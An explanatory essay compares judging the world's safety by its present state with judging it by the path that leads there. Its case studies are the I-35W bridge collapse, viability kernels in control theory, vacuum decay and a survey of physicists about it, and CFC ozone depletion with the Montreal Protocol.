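# Judging the World at One Moment or by the Path That Led There

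## Judging a state of the world and judging the path to it

We can judge whether the world is in good order by its state at one moment, or by the course of events that led to that moment and continues from it. Bridge inspectors, doctors, climate modellers and people who train AI systems all face this choice, and usually both methods give the same answer. They give different answers when a cause is already in place but its damage is still to come, because the world may then look fine at that moment even though it is heading for disaster.

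The Interstate 35W bridge in Minneapolis is an everyday example. It opened in 1967 and fell during the evening rush hour of 1 August 2007, killing 13 people and injuring 145, as Claims Journal (2008) reported. Its beams met at gusset plates, flat steel sheets that hold a truss's joints together. One of these plates was half an inch thick but should have been one inch. State and federal inspectors missed the flaw for some forty years because, according to the Minnesota Historical Society's *I-35W Bridge Collapse*, nobody routinely checked finished bridges for design errors. The inspectors did report corrosion and cracks, but the state's bridge engineer explained in MPR News' *Why did no one ever look at the gusset plates?* (2008) that experts had thought the plates were the strongest part. The chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the collapse, said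 in MPR News' *NTSB investigators surprised by what they found* (2008) that bridge inspections would not have identified the design error.

In 1967, the thin plate did not yet make the collapse certain. Later modifications added weight, and on the last day nearly 300 tons of construction equipment stood over the weak point. Until then, an engineer who had done the right calculation could have strengthened the joint or kept the load away.

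### Terms and notation

A *world state* is everything that is true of the world at one time, whether or not anyone can observe it. The thickness of the gusset plate was part of the world state during the decades when nobody checked it against the design. A *path*, or trajectory, is the sequence of world states and actions over a period. *State Space of X-Risk Trajectories* (Kristoffersson and Shovelain, 2020) applies this picture to humanity's survival. Each world state is a point, history is a line through such points, and an existential catastrophe is a region that the line can enter but never leave.

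*Snapshot evaluation* judges the world by features observed at one time, without predicting what follows. *Look-ahead evaluation* judges a state by the futures that can or will follow from it. The two can differ even when given the same facts. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) compares a car travelling at 80 km/h one metre from a curb with the same car a kilometre away. Neither car is damaged, so an evaluator who checks only for damage passes both. An evaluator who works out the braking distance knows that the nearer car will hit the curb whatever the driver does.

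A *complete state* is a description of the present that includes enough detail that knowing the past would not improve any prediction. Mathematicians call this the Markov property. A photograph of a ball in flight is not a complete state because it leaves out the ball's velocity, so a second photograph from a moment earlier would help predict where the ball will land. Once the description includes position, velocity, spin and wind, the earlier photograph no longer helps.

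In simple notation, the world moves from one moment to the next by a rule:

next state = f(state, action)

Here f stands for the way the world works. Where chance plays a part, f gives a probability for each possible next state. Let G be the set of acceptable states. A snapshot evaluator checks whether the present state appears to lie in G. A look-ahead evaluator who wants the world to stay acceptable needs a smaller set, the states from which somebody can keep the world in G:

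Viab(G) = all states in G from which at least one sequence of actions keeps every later state in G

This set is called the *viability kernel* in control theory, the mathematics of steering systems. Kittel, Koch and colleagues (2017), in *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms*, credit the idea to the mathematician Aubin and his collaborators, and illustrate it with ducklings on a river. The ducklings are safe in the nest without effort, and safe in the calm water nearby as long as they swim against the current. Both places belong to the kernel, even though a duckling that stops swimming in the calm water drifts towards a waterfall it can never climb back up. Being in the kernel therefore guarantees only that a good course of action exists, not that anyone will take it.

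A *recoverable state* is a state from which at least one course of action still avoids catastrophe. If G contains every state short of catastrophe, the recoverable states and the viability kernel are the same set. With a stricter G they differ, because a world can sometimes leave the acceptable region for a while and return. Kittel and colleagues distinguish such cases from "sunny abysses", where the world is in a desirable state now but can return to the desirable region only a limited number of times before losing it for good.

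Irreversibility is a separate issue. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) points out that an irreversible step does no harm if the best results attainable after it are as good as those attainable before.

The kernel also depends on what people can do. According to *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021), even the most severe control fails outside the kernel. The remaining options are to relax the constraints, find stronger controls or change the system's dynamics.

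Mathias, Anderies and Janssen (2017), in *On our rapidly shrinking capacity to comply with the planetary boundaries*, computed such a kernel for the climate. Their acceptable set was a carbon dioxide concentration below 550 parts per million (ppm) until 2100. They used DICE, a common model of the economy and the climate, with six variables that could each take eleven values. They worked backwards from the limit in five-year steps to find every state from which some policy could still keep the concentration below it. If effective policies began in 2010, the lowest possible peak was 440 ppm. It rose to 495 ppm if they began in 2025 and 538 ppm if they began in 2035. With any later start, the concentration exceeded the limit under every policy in the model.

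A world that let 2035 pass would at first still have less than 550 ppm in its air, so it would seem acceptable if judged only by its concentration at that moment, even though it had already left the kernel. The date itself deserves little weight, since it rests on one model, a coarse grid and an assumed limit on how fast emissions can fall.

### A toy model

Two states, A and B, look the same and both score 10 today. State B contains a hidden fuse.

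| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Visible condition | sound | sound |
| Hidden fuse | none | burning |
| Score today | 10 | 10 |
| Score tomorrow if nobody acts | 10 | −100 |

The visible condition and today's score are identical in A and B, so an evaluator who observes only these must give both the same verdict. The complete descriptions differ, since A is (sound, no fuse) and B is (sound, burning fuse). Applying f to each gives a two-day total of 20 for A and −90 for B.

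Let G be the set of states with a score of zero or more. Both A and B are in G today. If nobody can reach the fuse, only A is in the viability kernel, and B is beyond recovery even though it still scores 10. Now suppose that any fuse can be cut, which lowers today's score by 3 points. B becomes recoverable, although nothing about B itself has changed.

An evaluator who cannot see whether there is a fuse can still look ahead, using a probability p that there is one. Waiting has an expected two-day total of 20(1 − p) − 90p, or 20 − 110p. Cutting yields 7 today and 10 tomorrow in either state, for a total of 17, so it is the better choice whenever p exceeds 3/110, about 2.7 per cent. Good forecasting can thus make up for part of what the evaluator cannot observe, but in state A, where there is no fuse, cutting loses 3 points.

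*Foresight evaluation* judges an action by the results the evaluator can expect before anyone knows the outcome, while *hindsight evaluation* judges it by its actual results. With p at 1 per cent, waiting has an expected total of 18.9 and is the right choice in foresight, but it looks terrible in hindsight if the state turns out to be B.

### Three reasons why a snapshot can fail

Sometimes part of the state is unobserved, as with the fuse in the toy model. The extreme case is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of the vacuum of space that Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) say would spread at nearly the speed of light. Sometimes the evaluator has every relevant fact but does not consider what will happen next, like someone who notes the speed of the car and its distance from the curb but records only that the car is undamaged. Some people also hold that the past matters in itself. They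 may think a fortune gained by fraud is worth less than an equal fortune earned honestly, even if everything that happens from now on would be the same.

Missing observations and missing forecasts are both problems of prediction. A better instrument can reveal the fuse, and a braking calculation can predict the crash. Whether the past matters in itself is a question of value, so two people can disagree about the fraudulent fortune even if they agree on every fact about the present and the future.

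In practice the two problems of prediction often occur together. In the case of the Minneapolis bridge, the NTSB criticised officials for paying too little attention to gusset plates during inspections, where they might have noticed distortions such as bowing, and for leaving the plates out of load ratings, the calculations of how much weight a bridge can carry. Closer inspection of the plates would have improved the snapshot of the bridge's condition. A load rating is a form of look-ahead evaluation, because it concerns what would happen under future traffic.

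### The defence of judging states

If the description of a state is complete, and the evaluator judges the state by the futures that can follow, then the path adds no information about safety. This is a strong argument against concluding from such cases that only paths should be judged.

The argument depends only on the rule f. Let V(s) be the best total score still obtainable from state s over a fixed number of days. To calculate V(s), the evaluator takes each available action, adds its score today to the best total obtainable from the state that f produces, and picks the largest sum. This calculation uses no earlier state, so two paths that arrive at the same s, with the same actions available and the same number of days remaining, must receive the same V.

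Danger can also be judged from the present state. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) divides all states into unsafe, irrecoverable and safe, where an irrecoverable state is one that will lead to an unsafe state whatever anyone does. Once an engineer has listed the unsafe states, the system's dynamics alone determine which of the others are irrecoverable. The classification doesn't depend on how the system reached its present state.

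On this view, a past event can endanger the future only through something it leaves behind in the present. Rabies is an example. *Rabies*, a hazard profile from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, gives an incubation period that usually lasts 4 to 12 weeks. During that time, no test approved by the World Health Organization can detect the infection, but prompt wound washing and vaccination can still prevent the disease. Once symptoms appear, it is almost always fatal. When a doctor asks a healthy-looking patient about dog bites, a bite matters because it is evidence that the virus is in the patient's body now. If a reliable test showed exactly where the virus was and how far it had spread, the doctor would learn nothing more about the patient's chances from hearing about the bite.

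The climate calculation also supports the defence, although Mathias and colleagues conclude from it that climate targets should be set as trajectories, because single points mean little in a system with long delays. Their calculation discredits only a target that consists of one number, the concentration of carbon dioxide. The kernel is a set of states, each of which includes the carbon stored in the upper ocean and the current rate of emission control. It can be calculated without knowing how the world reached any of those states.

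The defence is correct as a claim about safety, but only under two conditions. The first is that the evaluator can observe the full state. An evaluator who sees only part of it has to estimate the rest, and the past is often the best evidence available for that. Including a record of the past in the state makes it complete on paper, but this means the visible present was not enough. No one can come close to observing the full state of a whole society. As *State Space of X-Risk Trajectories* illustrates, two researchers may agree on how an intervention would change the world's path and still disagree on whether it would be enough, because they disagree about where the world is now.

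The other condition is reliable prediction. A forecast must reach far enough ahead to include the failure. If the fuse in the toy model took three days to burn, an evaluator who looked only one day ahead would give A and B the same total, even if they could see the fuse. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) assumes that every irrecoverable state leads to a safety violation within some fixed number of steps, so a planner who looks that far ahead can avoid the violation. This assumption is more plausible for a car near a curb than for a harm that takes decades to appear.

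The forecast can be difficult even with full observation and correct rules. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (2026) describes a search that can produce an unsafe plan without reporting any danger, even when every state is visible. The search examines a state and marks it as seen. It then finds that another state inevitably leads to failure and looks for a way around it. The alternative runs through the state already marked, so the search does not examine that state again, and the finished plan still leads to failure. The remedy is to repeat the whole search, so that it rechecks earlier states using the dangers it found later.

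## Vacuum decay: a catastrophe that can begin before anyone can see it

Vacuum decay is a hypothetical event that no instrument on Earth could detect in advance, because its effects would travel almost as fast as the light that would reveal it. Someone with the right instrument could find a burning fuse or an undersized gusset plate, even one that had escaped notice for years. According to standard calculations, vacuum decay is extraordinarily unlikely on any timescale that matters to people. It is still a useful case because the physics is exact enough to distinguish what is already in the world from what anyone can observe.

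### False and true vacuum

Modern physics describes the world in terms of fields that fill all of space, such as the electromagnetic field. Particles are small disturbances in these fields, and a vacuum is the arrangement of the fields with the lowest energy, with no particles present. An arrangement can seem to have the lowest energy even though a lower one exists. The forum post *Vacuum Decay*, by Stone, Wright and Saleh, compares this to a ball in a hollow on a hillside, which stays there because it lacks the energy to climb out, even though the bottom of the hill is lower.

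The shape of the hillside corresponds to a *potential*, V(φ), which gives the energy density of space when a field has the value φ. Devoto, Devoto and colleagues (2022), in *False vacuum decay*, work with an example that looks like this in convenient units:

V(φ) = φ⁴/4 − 1.3φ³/3 + 0.15φ²

This potential has a minimum at φ = 0, where V is zero, and a deeper one at φ = 1, where V is about −0.033. A barrier about 0.004 high separates them at φ = 0.3. If the field is 0 everywhere, any small push raises its energy, and it returns to 0. Physicists call this state a *false vacuum* and the deeper minimum the *true vacuum*. A false vacuum is *metastable*, meaning that it survives small disturbances but can still decay.

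In classical physics, an undisturbed field would stay in the false vacuum for ever. Quantum mechanics allows tunnelling, in which a system gets through a barrier it lacks the energy to climb. Coleman (1977), in *Fate of the false vacuum*, points out that an infinitely old universe would therefore have reached the true vacuum already, however slow the decay. But our universe has a finite age. It began hot and far from any vacuum, and may have settled into a false one as it cooled.

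A false vacuum that lasts very long is hard to distinguish directly from a true one, as Lagnese, Surace and colleagues note in *Detecting a long lived false vacuum with quantum quenches*. They suddenly changed the conditions in a simplified quantum model of a magnet and followed its magnetisation over time. The pattern of fluctuations differed between a false and a true vacuum long before any decay. This result for a model magnet does not settle whether our own vacuum is false, but it shows that a series of measurements can sometimes reveal a difference that a single measurement cannot.

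### How a bubble forms

The whole of space cannot tunnel at once, because the barrier grows with the volume that changes and would be infinitely high for an infinite universe. The change has to start in a small region. Coleman compares the process to the boiling of a superheated liquid, where small bubbles of vapour form. Most of them shrink, but occasionally one is large enough to grow until all the liquid has turned to vapour. In a false vacuum, quantum fluctuations produce the bubbles, rather than heat.

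Two amounts of energy decide what happens to a bubble. The true vacuum inside has less energy than the false vacuum it replaced, so converting more volume releases energy. The wall between the two costs energy, because the field there has to pass through the values on the barrier. Let σ be the energy in each unit of wall area, and ΔV the energy that each unit of volume releases when it converts. A motionless bubble of radius r with a thin wall then has a net energy of

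E(r) = 4πr²σ − (4/3)πr³ΔV

The energy needed to form a bubble's wall grows with the square of the radius, and the energy released inside the bubble grows with the cube, so the energy released exceeds the wall's energy only if the bubble is large enough. The table gives radii in units of σ/ΔV and energies in units of 4πσ³/ΔV².

| Radius | Cost of the wall | Gain from the volume | Net energy |
|---|---|---|---|
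| 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.67 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 | 16 | 21.33 | −5.33 |

The net energy peaks at a radius of 2. A motionless bubble smaller than this loses energy by shrinking, so it collapses. A larger one loses energy by growing, so it expands. Tunnelling does not change the total energy, however, so a bubble that tunnels into existence appears where the cost and the gain cancel, at a radius of 3:

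R = 3σ/ΔV

Coleman derived this critical radius in 1977, and *String-induced vacuum decay and its gravitational wave signatures* (2025) gives the same expression. The bubble appears at rest and then expands. As long as the wall is thin, all the energy from the converted volume goes into it, so the wall speeds up quickly. Behind the wall, the particles and forces are different, and ordinary chemistry is impossible.

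Coleman's formula for how often such bubbles appear, per unit of volume and per unit of time, is

Γ/V = A exp(−B)

The exponent B depends on how hard the barrier is to get through, and it affects the rate far more than the prefactor A does. When the two vacua differ little in energy, Coleman's result is B = 27π²σ⁴/(2ΔV³), in units that set the speed of light and the reduced Planck constant to 1. If B is 100, exp(−B) is about 10⁻⁴³. Doubling σ multiplies B by 16, and exp(−B) drops to about 10⁻⁶⁹⁵. Small changes in assumptions about the barrier therefore change the rate enormously.

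The process is also memoryless. With a constant rate, a region of false vacuum that has lasted ten billion years is no closer to decaying than one that formed yesterday. Its age tells someone who knows A and B nothing more, but is imperfect evidence about the rate for someone who doesn't.

### How long our vacuum should last

The best-studied candidate for a false vacuum is the present state of the Higgs field, which gives elementary particles such as electrons their mass. The field's potential follows from the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and all their known forces except gravity. Physicists have tested this theory at the Large Hadron Collider in collisions of about 10⁴ gigaelectronvolts (GeV), a unit of energy. When they extend its equations to much higher energies, the Higgs potential turns downwards at field values of around 10¹⁰ GeV, according to Devoto and colleagues.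 If the equations still hold there, our vacuum is probably a false one.

In *Scale-invariant Instantons and the Complete Lifetime of the Standard Model*, Andreassen, Frost and Schwartz (2017) calculated how long the vacuum should last. They found a B of about 1,900, so the factor exp(−B) in the decay rate is about 10⁻⁸²⁶, and they calculated a lifetime of 10¹⁶¹ years. The universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old. Their 68 per cent confidence range runs from 10¹⁰² to 10³²¹ years, and they are 95 per cent confident that the lifetime exceeds 10⁶⁵ years.

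*A new connection between WIMP dark matter and the hierarchy problem* (2025) defines the lifetime of the vacuum as the time by which a bubble has a substantial chance of having formed somewhere in an observer's *past light cone*. This region contains every place and time from which light could have reached the observer by now. Andreassen and colleagues calculated the chance that a bubble has already formed in ours. Their central figure is 10⁻⁶⁰⁶, with a range from about 10⁻¹²⁴⁴ to 10⁻³⁶⁷.

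An independent calculation, *State-of-the-Art Calculation of the Decay Rate of Electroweak Vacuum in Standard Model* (2017), gives a rate of about 10⁻⁵⁵⁴ bubbles per billion years in each cubic gigaparsec, a cube about 3.3 billion light years on a side. Andreassen and colleagues' central estimate is about 10⁻⁶⁰⁹ in the same units. The results differ by about 55 orders of magnitude, but this is much less than the uncertainty in either calculation, and both give a negligible chance of decay.

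Most of that uncertainty comes from the mass of the top quark, the heaviest known elementary particle, as *Decay Rate of Electroweak Vacuum in the Standard Model and Beyond* (2018) confirms. With other quantities at their central values, Andreassen and colleagues found that the vacuum is completely stable if the mass is below 171.18 GeV. They used a measured value of 173.1 ± 0.6 GeV and excluded stability with 99.3 per cent confidence. *Constraining the real singlet extension of the Standard Model* (2026) gives a current value of 172.4 ± 0.7 GeV, which is closer to the boundary, and concludes that measurements cannot yet rule out stability. There is also some doubt about what experimenters measure, because they infer the mass by comparing collisions with computer simulations, whose mass parameter may differ slightly from the one in the equations.

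Better data could settle this part of the question. Andreassen and colleagues estimated that the uncertainty in the top quark's mass would have to fall below 0.25 GeV to exclude stability at the stricter level of three standard deviations. Baer and Barger (2026) write in *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* that a future electron–positron collider could reduce that uncertainty to a few hundredths of a GeV.

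Undiscovered physics, such as new particles or quantum gravity, could stabilise the vacuum or make it easier for it to decay. Andreassen and colleagues say this is why nobody can sensibly calculate a minimum lifetime that allows for unknown physics. The figure of 10¹⁶¹ years and its confidence range hold only if the Standard Model remains correct at energies far beyond any experiment.

### A bubble 1,000 light years away

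Suppose that a bubble forms today at a point 1,000 light years from Earth, and that Earth and this point are at rest relative to each other. Coleman's expansion law gives its radius r at a time t after it forms:

r² = R² + c²t²

Here c is the speed of light and R is the starting radius. From this law, Devoto and colleagues derive the speed of the wall:

v = c/√(1 + R²/(c²t²))

For the Standard Model, they estimate that light would cross the distance R in about 10⁻⁴⁰ seconds. The wall starts from rest and reaches 99 per cent of the speed of light after about seven times as long. One second after the bubble forms, the wall is slower than light by less than one part in 10⁸⁰.

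Let D be the distance to Earth. The wall arrives when r equals D, at the time √(D² − R²)/c. Because R is much smaller than D, this is 1,000 years to any measurable precision. The first light from the bubble leaves the wall at the start, travels a distance of D − R, and arrives at the time (D − R)/c. Earth's warning is therefore almost exactly R/c, or about 10⁻⁴⁰ seconds. The law approximates the wall as thin, but the conclusion hardly depends on this. Coleman assumed a much larger R, about the size of a proton, which gives a warning of about 10⁻²⁴ seconds, and he wrote that there would be "essentially no warning".

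For 1,000 years, then, life on Earth goes on as usual. In year 500 the bubble has a radius of 500 light years and has destroyed every star inside it. An astronomer who looks at the bubble's place of origin that year sees light that left 500 years before the bubble formed. A star directly between that place and Earth, 600 light years from Earth, met the wall in year 400. It still shines in Earth's sky, and its last light arrives in year 1,000, at almost the same moment as the wall. No star goes dark in Earth's sky before the wall arrives, so even a complete survey would find nothing wrong.

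An inspector who checks the state of the Earth in year 500 would find nothing wrong, because the bubble is in a part of the world state that nobody on Earth can observe. An evaluator who had the full state for that year and knew the expansion law could work out when the wall will reach Earth. The example therefore doesn't undermine the defence of judging complete states by what follows from them.

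Knowing the past would not help the inspector either, because even a perfect record of everything that has happened on Earth, and of all the light that has reached it, would contain no trace of the bubble. Someone who judged the world by this record would therefore reach the same verdict as someone who looked only once. A doctor can suspect rabies because the patient noticed the dog bite, but nobody on Earth could yet have noticed the bubble forming.

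A forecaster can still estimate how likely it is that a bubble is on its way. At the central decay rate estimated by Andreassen and colleagues, the chance that one has already formed within 1,000 light years and has yet to reach us is negligible, about 10⁻⁶³⁴. Nobody knows a way to stop a bubble, unlike the fuse in the toy model, which can be cut. If a bubble were on its way, Earth would have left the set of recoverable states when the bubble formed.

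Vacuum decay also creates a problem for the strict definition of the viability kernel. In a metastable universe a bubble could form anywhere at any time, so no course of action can guarantee that every later state is acceptable. The kernel would be empty, so every state would fail, however safe it was in practice. An evaluator would do better to require a low enough chance of catastrophe over some period, such as the next thousand years.

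### Which moment counts as "now"

In the example, a bubble forms "today" 1,000 light years away. According to special relativity, what counts as "today" at that distance depends on how the observer is moving, so two observers who pass each other on Earth disagree about which distant events are happening at that moment. For an observer moving at speed v towards a place at distance D, "now" at that place is later by vD/c² than it is for an observer at rest.

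At walking pace, the difference over 1,000 light years is between two and three minutes. At 30 kilometres per second, roughly the speed at which the Earth orbits the Sun, it is about 37 days. A traveller moving away from the bubble's place of origin at 90 per cent of the speed of light would differ from an observer at rest by 900 years. If this traveller passed Earth in year 500, the bubble would be 500 years old by Earth's reckoning and would not yet have formed by the traveller's, and both reckonings would be correct.

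"The state of the whole universe at one time" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies whose time it is. The example uses the time of observers at rest relative to Earth and to the bubble's place of origin. Cosmologists often use *cosmic time*, which follows the general expansion of the universe, and Coleman uses it to discuss when a false vacuum would decay. Either choice gives a definite answer to whether the bubble is part of the present state.

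The choice also affects what an evaluator can learn from a complete state. By Earth's reckoning, the state in year 500 includes the bubble, so its arrival is certain. By the traveller's reckoning, the state at that same moment on Earth contains only false vacuum at the distant point. Because tunnelling is random, even a perfect description of that state gives only a probability that a bubble will form there. All observers agree about whether light from the bubble's formation has had time to reach Earth. During the 1,000 years it has not, so no observer, whatever their speed, could warn Earth in year 500.

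### What physicists think

No one can tell from equations whether the Standard Model remains correct at untested energies, so Stone and colleagues asked specialists for their judgement. Of the 105 researchers they identified with expertise in quantum field theory and cosmology, 20 replied. The respondents came from 17 institutions, half were professors, and 85 per cent had published on vacuum decay.

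The first question was how likely it is that our apparent vacuum is only metastable. The mean answer was 45.6 per cent, but few respondents held a view close to the mean. Seven gave answers between 0 and 10 per cent, six answered 50 per cent, and seven answered between 70 and 95 per cent. Many of those who chose 50 per cent said they did not think anyone could give a firm number. In 14 of the 20 explanations, respondents agreed that the Standard Model implies metastability but thought the model is probably wrong or subject to change at very high energies. They disagreed about what to conclude from that.

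The second question was how likely it is, assuming the vacuum is metastable, that arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably cause a decay, on purpose or by accident. Eleven of the 20 answered zero, while five gave answers of 90 per cent or more. This split is more informative than an average. Stone and colleagues report a mean of 18.8 per cent, which does not fit these counts. Five answers of at least 90, with the single answers of 50 and 10 that they also describe, average at least 25.5 per cent over 20 people.

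Stone and colleagues do not claim that their respondents represent the profession. Some physicists declined to take part because they feared that journalists would present the results as a warning about existing accelerators. Stone and colleagues speculate that the same fear may have led some respondents to give lower answers to the second question. They state that the survey has no bearing on the safety of current or planned facilities. In their forum post, Stone, Wright and Saleh add that scientists in China could not open the online form. When they counted only respondents who had published on the subject and rated their own judgement highly, the mean answer to the second question rose from 18.8 to 36.3 per cent, but this group was so small that the rise may mean little.

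### Cosmic rays and the safety of accelerators

Of the eleven who answered zero to the second question, four argued that if anything could induce a decay, some natural process would have done so long ago. Respondents at the other extreme argued that a sufficiently advanced civilisation could do anything the laws of physics permit. For particle accelerators, the record of natural collisions supports the first argument.

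Cosmic rays, fast particles from space that are mostly protons and light atomic nuclei, constantly strike the Earth's atmosphere. *Destroying the universe* discusses the most energetic one ever detected. If it had struck a stationary proton head on, the energy available in the collision would have been roughly 50 times that of a collision at the LHC. Many such collisions have occurred during the Earth's history, and many more elsewhere, without destroying the Earth. If collisions of this kind readily set off vacuum decay, they would have done so before anyone built an accelerator. *Destroying the universe* concludes that the next few generations of colliders pose no danger.

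It is hard to estimate the natural risk of vacuum decay from our survival alone. If a collision had started a decay nearby, nobody would be left to record it, so any living observer will find an unbroken record of survival, even if such events are common. The conclusion about accelerators is less affected, because nature produces so many comparable collisions that an accelerator would add very little to whatever risk already exists.

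Some respondents appealed to the early universe, which was far hotter and denser than anything today, but the evidence here is weaker. *Destroying the universe* notes compelling evidence for temperatures corresponding to a few thousandths of a GeV. Physicists generally assume that the universe was once much hotter, but they have no direct evidence of it.

The argument from cosmic rays is also limited to what happens in nature. It is strong for a machine that repeats natural collisions at lower energy, but provides little evidence about technology that creates conditions found nowhere in nature. *Destroying the universe* accepts this limit and does not treat the cosmic-ray record as a guide to what a galaxy-scale civilisation could do.

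In this argument, the past is evidence about f, the rule that determines what follows from a given state and action. Physicists cannot derive f with certainty at energies they have never tested, so they look at what happened when the same action occurred in nature. When the action has no natural precedent, they must rely on theory, and the survey shows how much specialists disagree about what theory predicts.

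## CFCs and habitat loss: harm that appears decades after the cause

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) hardly occur in nature, so there was no natural record of their effect on the atmosphere when manufacturers began to sell them around 1930. Chemists could test them only in the laboratory, where they performed very well. More than forty years passed before anyone worked out that CFCs would destroy ozone, and another eleven before anyone reported severe damage. Clearing a habitat can also do harm that takes decades to appear, because species that survive in the remaining patches may slowly die out. Ecologists can sometimes calculate that harm in advance.

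### Why CFCs seemed safe

Refrigerators in the 1920s used ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride. All three are poisonous and two are flammable, so a leak at night could kill a family. Thomas Midgley and Albert Henne, who worked for General Motors, looked for a refrigerant that was neither flammable nor poisonous, and settled on the compound now called CFC-12. They tested it on guinea pigs, and in 1930 Midgley demonstrated it to the American Chemical Society by inhaling some and blowing out a candle with it. Underwriters' Laboratories, an American safety-testing organisation, later placed CFC-12 in its least toxic class, for gases that cause no apparent injury over two hours at concentrations of about 20 per cent.

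These tests covered poisoning, fire and explosion, which were the known dangers of refrigerants, and their results were correct. CFC-12 passed because its molecules react with almost nothing at ground level. For the same reason, CFCs do not break down in the lower atmosphere or wash out in rain, so they last long enough to reach the ozone layer.

CFC use spread in the 1950s, and concentrations in the air rose quickly after about 1960. In *Halogenated Hydrocarbons in and over the Atlantic*, Lovelock, Maggs and Wade (1973) reported finding one of the compounds in ocean air far from any factory, and saw no conceivable hazard in it. That was a reasonable judgement of the air at the time, because a few dozen parts per trillion could not have poisoned anyone. They had no forecast of the damage the compound would later cause.

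### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, where it absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can cause skin cancer. Air takes years to carry CFCs to the upper stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light is strong enough to break the molecules apart and release chlorine atoms (Cl), which react with ozone (O₃) in two steps:

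Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first step destroys an ozone molecule. The second uses up a free oxygen atom, which could otherwise have formed new ozone, and releases the chlorine to repeat both steps. One chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction binds it.

Molina and Rowland (1974) published this prediction in *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes*. They estimated that CFCs stay in the atmosphere for 40 to 150 years and that concentrations could reach 10 to 30 times the level at the time. They needed to know how much industry was producing, how the molecules absorb light and how chlorine reacts with ozone, but they did not need to observe any loss of ozone. Their paper is a good example of look-ahead evaluation. It led many people and some governments to give up CFCs in spray cans by 1980.

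Better instruments might have revealed the damage even earlier. In *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s*, Guan, Santer and colleagues (2026) examined what scientists could have detected with today's satellites from 1950 onwards. They ran a model of climate and atmospheric chemistry 16 times from slightly different starting conditions to separate human influence from natural variation. In the upper stratosphere over the tropics, human-caused ozone loss would have been detectable at 95 per cent confidence by 1957. The main cause at that point was carbon tetrachloride, an industrial solvent already in wide use by the 1930s.

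The result depends on measuring ozone at separate heights. Between 1950 and 1960, natural variation in total ozone overhead was at least twice as large as the human-caused loss at every latitude in the model. Even a perfect record of total ozone would therefore have shown nothing unusual, although the damage had begun. The 1957 date relies on the model's estimate of natural variation in years when no satellite was measuring it. In the upper stratosphere, however, Guan and colleagues found that the model's variability closely matched satellite data from 2005 to 2014.

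Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin (1985) reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*. October ozone over the British station at Halley Bay had fallen from about 300 Dobson units to about 200. One hundred Dobson units equal a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at ground-level pressure.

Molina and Rowland's calculation had not predicted this, because it left out a process that occurs only in very cold air. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the ozone treaties, a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex traps cold air over Antarctica in winter and spring. Clouds form in the trapped air, and reactions on their particles convert relatively harmless chlorine compounds into forms that sunlight can split in spring. In simulations by Guan and colleagues, ozone loss in the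 lower stratosphere over Antarctica was detectable from 1976, about a decade before Farman and colleagues reported it.

The 1974 forecast was right about the danger but did not predict where the loss would become most severe. It was still good enough to act on, because cutting CFC emissions would have reduced the damage in Antarctica too.

### The Montreal Protocol and the world it avoided

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that restricts ozone-depleting substances, on 16 September 1987. Every country has since ratified it. In November 2026 the Ozone Secretariat put the phase-out of these substances at 99.5 per cent.

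In *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?*, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world without the treaty, where production of ozone-depleting substances grew by 3 per cent a year. Compared with 1980, the simulated world had lost 17 per cent of its ozone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065. By 2060, summer levels of the ultraviolet radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes.

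In the lower stratosphere over the tropics, ozone stayed roughly constant until about 2053, then collapsed to almost nothing by 2058. Growing ozone loss elsewhere had changed the air's circulation and cooled this region enough for the cloud chemistry that causes the Antarctic ozone hole to begin there. Someone measuring only this part of the atmosphere would have recorded no serious change for decades before the collapse.

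Seventy-eight years of uninterrupted growth after 1987 is a severe assumption. Even without a treaty, governments and companies would probably have cut back once the damage became obvious. But they might have acted late, and CFCs already in the air would have kept destroying ozone for decades.

The recovery has the same long delay. According to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000, well after the treaty. It cites the official 2022 assessment, which projected that ozone would return to its 1980 values by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. These dates are due for revision. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's web page *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) lists the executive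 summary of the next assessment and gives the end of 2026 as the date for the full report. A return to 1980 values would not undo all the damage, since the simulations by Guan and colleagues put the first losses more than twenty years before that.

A single year's ozone hole can make the ozone layer's recovery look faster or slower than it is. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest since 1992. WMO (2026) reports that its greatest ozone shortfall was 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of 25 million square kilometres, according to NOAA (2026). An unusually strong polar vortex had enlarged the region in which chlorine could destroy ozone. NOAA scientists still expect the ozone layer to recover later this century, and The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in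 a decade* (2026) reports an estimate that the hole will recover in the 2070s.

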